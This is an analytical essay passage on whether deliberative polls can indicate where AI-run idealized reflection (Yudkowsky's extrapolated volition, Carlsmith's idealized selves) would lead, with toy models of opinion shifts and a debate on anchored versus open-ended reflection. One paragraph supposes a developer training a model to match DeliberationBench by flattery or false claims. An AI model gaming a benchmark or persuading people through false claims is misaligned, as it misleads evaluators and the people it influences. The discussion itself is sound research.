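Forethought considers two people who both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible. They still have to agree on which experiences are best, including experiences nobody has had yet. If there is an objective answer, more people might come to believe it, but it could seem so alien that they don't want to act on it. If there isn't one, they needn't pick the same experiences.

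No experiment has tested these arguments. Carlsmith allows that many ways of reflecting might lead to similar places, and thinks it unlikely that many of his idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. But the full-consideration attitude, A\*, is supposed to be a single point, so even modest disagreement among those selves is a problem. Suppose a woman would end at 0.3 after considering the arguments in one order and at 0.8 after considering them in another. A weekend of deliberation that moves her from 0.5 to 0.59 lowers her closeness to 0.3 from 0.80 to 0.71 and raises her closeness to 0.8 from 0.70 to 0.79. Nobody could say whether the weekend had improved her view without first choosing between the two orders.

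### The inference from polls to AI

Philosophical doubts aside, the case for using deliberative polls as a guide goes like this:

1. A deliberative poll gives people some of the conditions that idealized reflection requires.
2. The resulting shifts are the first steps these people would take if they continued to reflect.
3. An AI could continue the process from there.
4. Therefore, the shifts indicate where reflection run by AI would lead.

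The claim about conditions is partly true. Yudkowsky's four conditions give a rough way to check it.

| Condition | What a deliberative poll provides |
|---|---|
| Knowing more | A booklet, opposing experts and measurable gains in factual knowledge |
| Thinking faster | Some extra hours of thought, at ordinary human ability |
| Being more the people we wish we were | Rules of civility and encouragement to listen |
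| Having grown up further together | A few days with a mixed group of strangers |

The deliberation weekend comes closest to idealized reflection in the knowledge it gives participants. It may also make them somewhat more like the people they wish they were, since many presumably want to be fair-minded, but the surveys don't measure this. No organizer can make participants more intelligent or give them a longer shared upbringing in a few days.

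It is harder to show that these shifts are first steps in the process philosophers have in mind. Most of the well-established changes are in beliefs, such as what prison costs or how much power wind can supply. A participant who stops supporting a policy after learning that it doesn't work is like Fred finding out where the diamond is. Carlsmith distinguishes learning facts from the other tasks of reflection, such as deciding which of two conflicting desires to keep. Full information doesn't settle such conflicts, so watching people learn facts gives little indication of how they would resolve them.

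The topics of the polls add to the problem. Forethought points out that people with rival theories of well-being can agree that health is valuable, because it helps with almost any goal. They may stop agreeing once technology lets each of them pursue exactly what they want. Someone who cares only about pleasure might then aim for undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy, which someone who cares about satisfying preferences would consider a poor life. Electricity is similar to health. The Texans could all want cheap, clean and reliable power without agreeing on anything more fundamental, and further reflection might expose differences that were irrelevant to the electric utility.

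Another difficulty is that the Dallas shifts faded, and the evidence doesn't establish why. If people reverted because the setting had produced the change, the weekend wasn't the start of a longer process of reflection. But if they had forgotten the arguments, an AI with a perfect memory might preserve what they had gained.

Current systems give little reason for confidence that an AI could continue the process. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to include how people influence one another, because a person deciding alone in a padded cell would develop differently. He expected social interaction to be very hard to predict. In five of the six models that Jang and colleagues tested, groups of LLM agents finished in nearly the same place whether or not they could see one another's arguments, much as if each agent had deliberated alone. A future system might do better, but it would need to follow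 how the people themselves would develop instead of drifting toward its own default.

The DeliberationBench results are more encouraging, because its chatbots moved real people in broadly the same direction as deliberative polls did. But Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar shifts don't imply similar mechanisms. Two processes can produce similar shifts at first and diverge later. A chatbot that moves people toward the polls' results on ranked-choice voting might not reliably help them think about what makes a life good.

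### One step, several destinations

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would follow only with a further assumption about how the steps continue. A small calculation shows how much this assumption matters. In the 21 polls, small groups moved by an average of 0.092 on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring direction. Suppose a group starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.592 in its first round of deliberation.

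If every round adds the same amount, its position after n rounds is

xₙ = 0.5 + 0.092n

and it reaches the end of the scale after about five and a half rounds, since 0.5 / 0.092 is 5.4. A neutral group would become as extreme as the scale allows, and nothing in the calculation depends on what the policy is.

Alternatively, each round might close a fixed share, k, of the remaining distance to the full-consideration attitude:

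xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + k(A\* − xₙ)

The steps then get smaller, and the view settles at A\*. But we can't work out A\* from the first step alone, because that step gives only the product k(A\* − 0.5), which is 0.092. A group that closes 46 per cent of the distance from 0.5 to 0.7 takes the same first step as one that closes 23 per cent of the distance to 0.9.

If the group goes all the way back to 0.5 between rounds, it makes no lasting progress, however many rounds it has.

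| What happens | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 5 | After round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each round adds 0.092 | 0.592 | 0.684 | 0.960 | 1 |
| Each round closes 46% of the distance to an A\* of 0.7 | 0.592 | 0.642 | 0.691 | 0.700 |
| Each round closes 23% of the distance to an A\* of 0.9 | 0.592 | 0.663 | 0.792 | 0.871 |
| The view returns to 0.5 before each round | 0.592 | 0.592 | 0.592 | 0.592 |

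An ordinary deliberative poll measures only the result of round 1, which is the same in every row.

A second round with the same people would help distinguish steady movement from complete reversion. It would help much less in showing whether A\* was 0.7 or 0.9, because those predictions differ by only 0.02 at that point, and random variation in people's answers can easily move a small group's average by 0.05.

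Partial reversion is probably more realistic than complete reversion, and it could be badly misleading. Suppose each round adds 0.092 but people keep only a third of their total shift between rounds, roughly the share that seemed to survive in Dallas before any comparison with the control group. The shift measured just after each round then approaches

0.092 / (1 − 1/3) = 0.138

The group's view would level off at about 0.64 after each round and fall to about 0.55 before the next. The limit would come from how quickly people forget. An observer who looked only at the surveys taken right after deliberation would see the view rise, slow down and settle, and could mistake that limit for the group's full-consideration attitude.

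Forethought suggests another possibility, that moral reflection is at least partly a random walk. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres will end up close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. If each round of deliberation moved a view by 0.092 in a random direction, its typical distance from the start after n rounds would be 0.092 × √n, or 0.46 after 25 rounds, ignoring the ends of the scale. The small fall in the spread of views after deliberative polls doesn't rule this out, because people may agree more after learning the same facts, then disagree more as they work out which ultimate values to keep.

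All of these figures probably overstate the first step. The 0.092 is the average size of shifts in either direction and includes some random variation, so it doesn't show that any group would keep moving the same way. The calculations also treat A\* as fixed, but it could move as people approach it if reflection alters their values.

### Judging the process by its results

It is hard to know whether a process of reflection is good, even if a good enough one would deserve trust wherever it led and make extrapolation unnecessary.

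Luskin and colleagues found little homogenization, polarization or domination and inferred that participants had mostly weighed the merits. They also suggest judging other kinds of deliberative event by how much they produce these effects. On this approach, people judge a process to be good because its results look undistorted, then trust the results because they judged the process to be good. A deliberative poll would pass this test even if it moved everybody toward the same mistake, as long as it didn't polarize them or favour the advantaged.

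This reasoning is not completely circular. Fishkin and Luskin can defend their conditions for deliberation, such as accurate facts and a hearing for each side, without looking at where opinion ends up. Researchers can check what participants have learned against the facts. The results could also have turned out badly, as they arguably did among the like-minded groups in Colorado. So the claim that participants in deliberative polls learn something and do not simply follow the loudest person has independent support. That support doesn't show that their values improve, because nobody has a list of correct values to check them against.

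Using deliberative polls to evaluate AI extends the circularity. DeliberationBench rates a chatbot more favourably if conversations with it shift opinion as the polls did, on the grounds that the polls are a legitimate form of influence. Hewitt and colleagues chose the polls because people who disagree about politics might still accept the procedure, which is a sensible reason. They also say the benchmark isn't intended as a target for optimizing models. A developer could train a model to reproduce the published shifts through flattery or false claims, and its score would then be no evidence that it had helped anyone think.

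Hewitt and colleagues also accept that some kinds of influence could improve people's understanding more than a deliberative poll does. That is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to reflect further than people can. If the AI's conclusion differs from what we would expect from the polls, it may have found something that participants missed or made a mistake. On a benchmark that rewards agreement with the polls, it would score lower in both cases.

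The same difficulty arises for a single person. If Carlsmith uses his present preferences to decide how he should reflect, those preferences may conflict, and he exempts them from the scrutiny he gives everything else. If he uses his idealized preferences, he first needs to know which process of idealization to use. His approval of the process afterward doesn't help much, because a brainwasher who made him want nothing but paperclips could also make him remember the brainwashing as enlightening.

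Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He thought different reasonable starting definitions of volition might lead to different stable endpoints, each best by its own standard. He was content with that as long as humanity ended up somewhere good to live. But someone then has to judge which endpoints are good places to live, using a standard that the process didn't produce.

### Should reflection stay tied to present values?

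One response is *anchored* reflection, which uses people's current values as the standard. The AI may correct factual errors, work out implications and point out contradictions, but a conclusion counts only if people can accept it given what they already care about. In *open-ended* reflection, the AI may follow arguments to conclusions that people today would reject, and the new values replace the old.

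The best argument for anchoring is that the reflection should remain the person's own. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition that the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own. Without some such tie, the AI in effect invents a new person and gives her authority over the old one. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a random pattern in a mathematical game would eventually die out. Enough education might turn the hunter into the scientist, but he probably would not have discovered what he had wanted all along.

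Anchoring also limits the damage from a faulty AI. If the system has a hidden default, as the simulated Korean citizens seemed to have, people get a chance to notice it before anyone acts on its conclusion. Yudkowsky recommended similar restraint between people. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, their friends should leave it there, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too ready to interfere with others for their own good.

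The best argument for open-ended reflection is that people's present values may be seriously wrong. Yudkowsky imagines showing the United States of 2000 to Americans from 1800. Some would be horrified that federal law had overruled the states on slavery. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. If the people of 1800 could have vetoed this future, they might have blocked changes that almost everyone now regards as progress.

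Forethought adds that much past progress came from people who protested against their own mistreatment. Chickens can't do that, and designers could build digital minds that never complain. If we are wronging beings that can't speak up, a process that must satisfy our present values may never correct the mistake. Forethought compares such constrained reflection to how politicians choose advisers. They pick people who share their outlook and ask how to put it into practice, so nobody tells them that the outlook is wrong.

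The argument from history is weaker than it first appears, however, because we judge the change from 1800 to 2000 by our own modern values. As Forethought observes, it is trivially true that values have moved toward modern ones. People with a different history might have been just as pleased with the values they ended up with. This doesn't cast doubt on whether abolishing slavery was an improvement, but it means we can't assume that values improve whenever they change.

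Yudkowsky also sketched a compromise that would give people's distant future selves a strong power to forbid but only a weak power to demand. If those selves valued cheesecake enormously for reasons that nobody today could follow, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Later in the same essay, he became less sure that such rules belonged in the initial procedure, since they might make its starting assumptions too hard to change.

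The experiments show that people's answers are not very steady, which is a practical problem for anchoring. In the polls that Stanford ran with Meta, many people in the control groups changed their positions between two surveys without deliberating. An AI that treated such answers as people's present values would be anchoring partly to noise. Broad goals may be steadier. In Texas, when the question left out cost, ratings of the importance of cutting pollution or meeting everyone's basic needs hardly changed over the weekend.

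Anchoring also relies on people's consent, which an AI may be able to win too easily. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so if people accept a conclusion after an AI explains it, that is weak evidence that the conclusion fits their values. It would be stronger evidence if an equally capable AI had argued the other side.

The main worry about open-ended reflection is that accidental influences could accumulate. People's final views at AmericaSpeaks depended on the table where they happened to sit, and the wording of the question affected whether liberals and conservatives moved apart on civil unions. An AI could repeat its reflection from many starting points and act only where the results agreed, much as Yudkowsky wanted it to hold back when the possible results varied too much. But repeated runs of one model share the same training,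 so their agreement might come from that training more than from people's values.

None of these experiments followed people through a change in their ultimate values, so they provide almost no evidence about what open-ended reflection would do. They do show people revising their policy views as they learn facts, which is most of what anchored reflection requires. This favours anchored reflection for decisions that would be hard to reverse. Open-ended reflection could still supply arguments and warnings for people to examine, just as LLM debates might help organizers find gaps in a briefing booklet. But people may dismiss a correct warning, as many Americans in 1800 would have dismissed one about slavery.

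Somebody also has to decide when a conclusion is acceptable. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He thought this would be difficult to set up safely, and recognized that even a good future would contain things that horrify people today. A minipublic might do the job better than one person because its members would disagree with one another, but they would still come from the society whose mistakes the AI was supposed to find.
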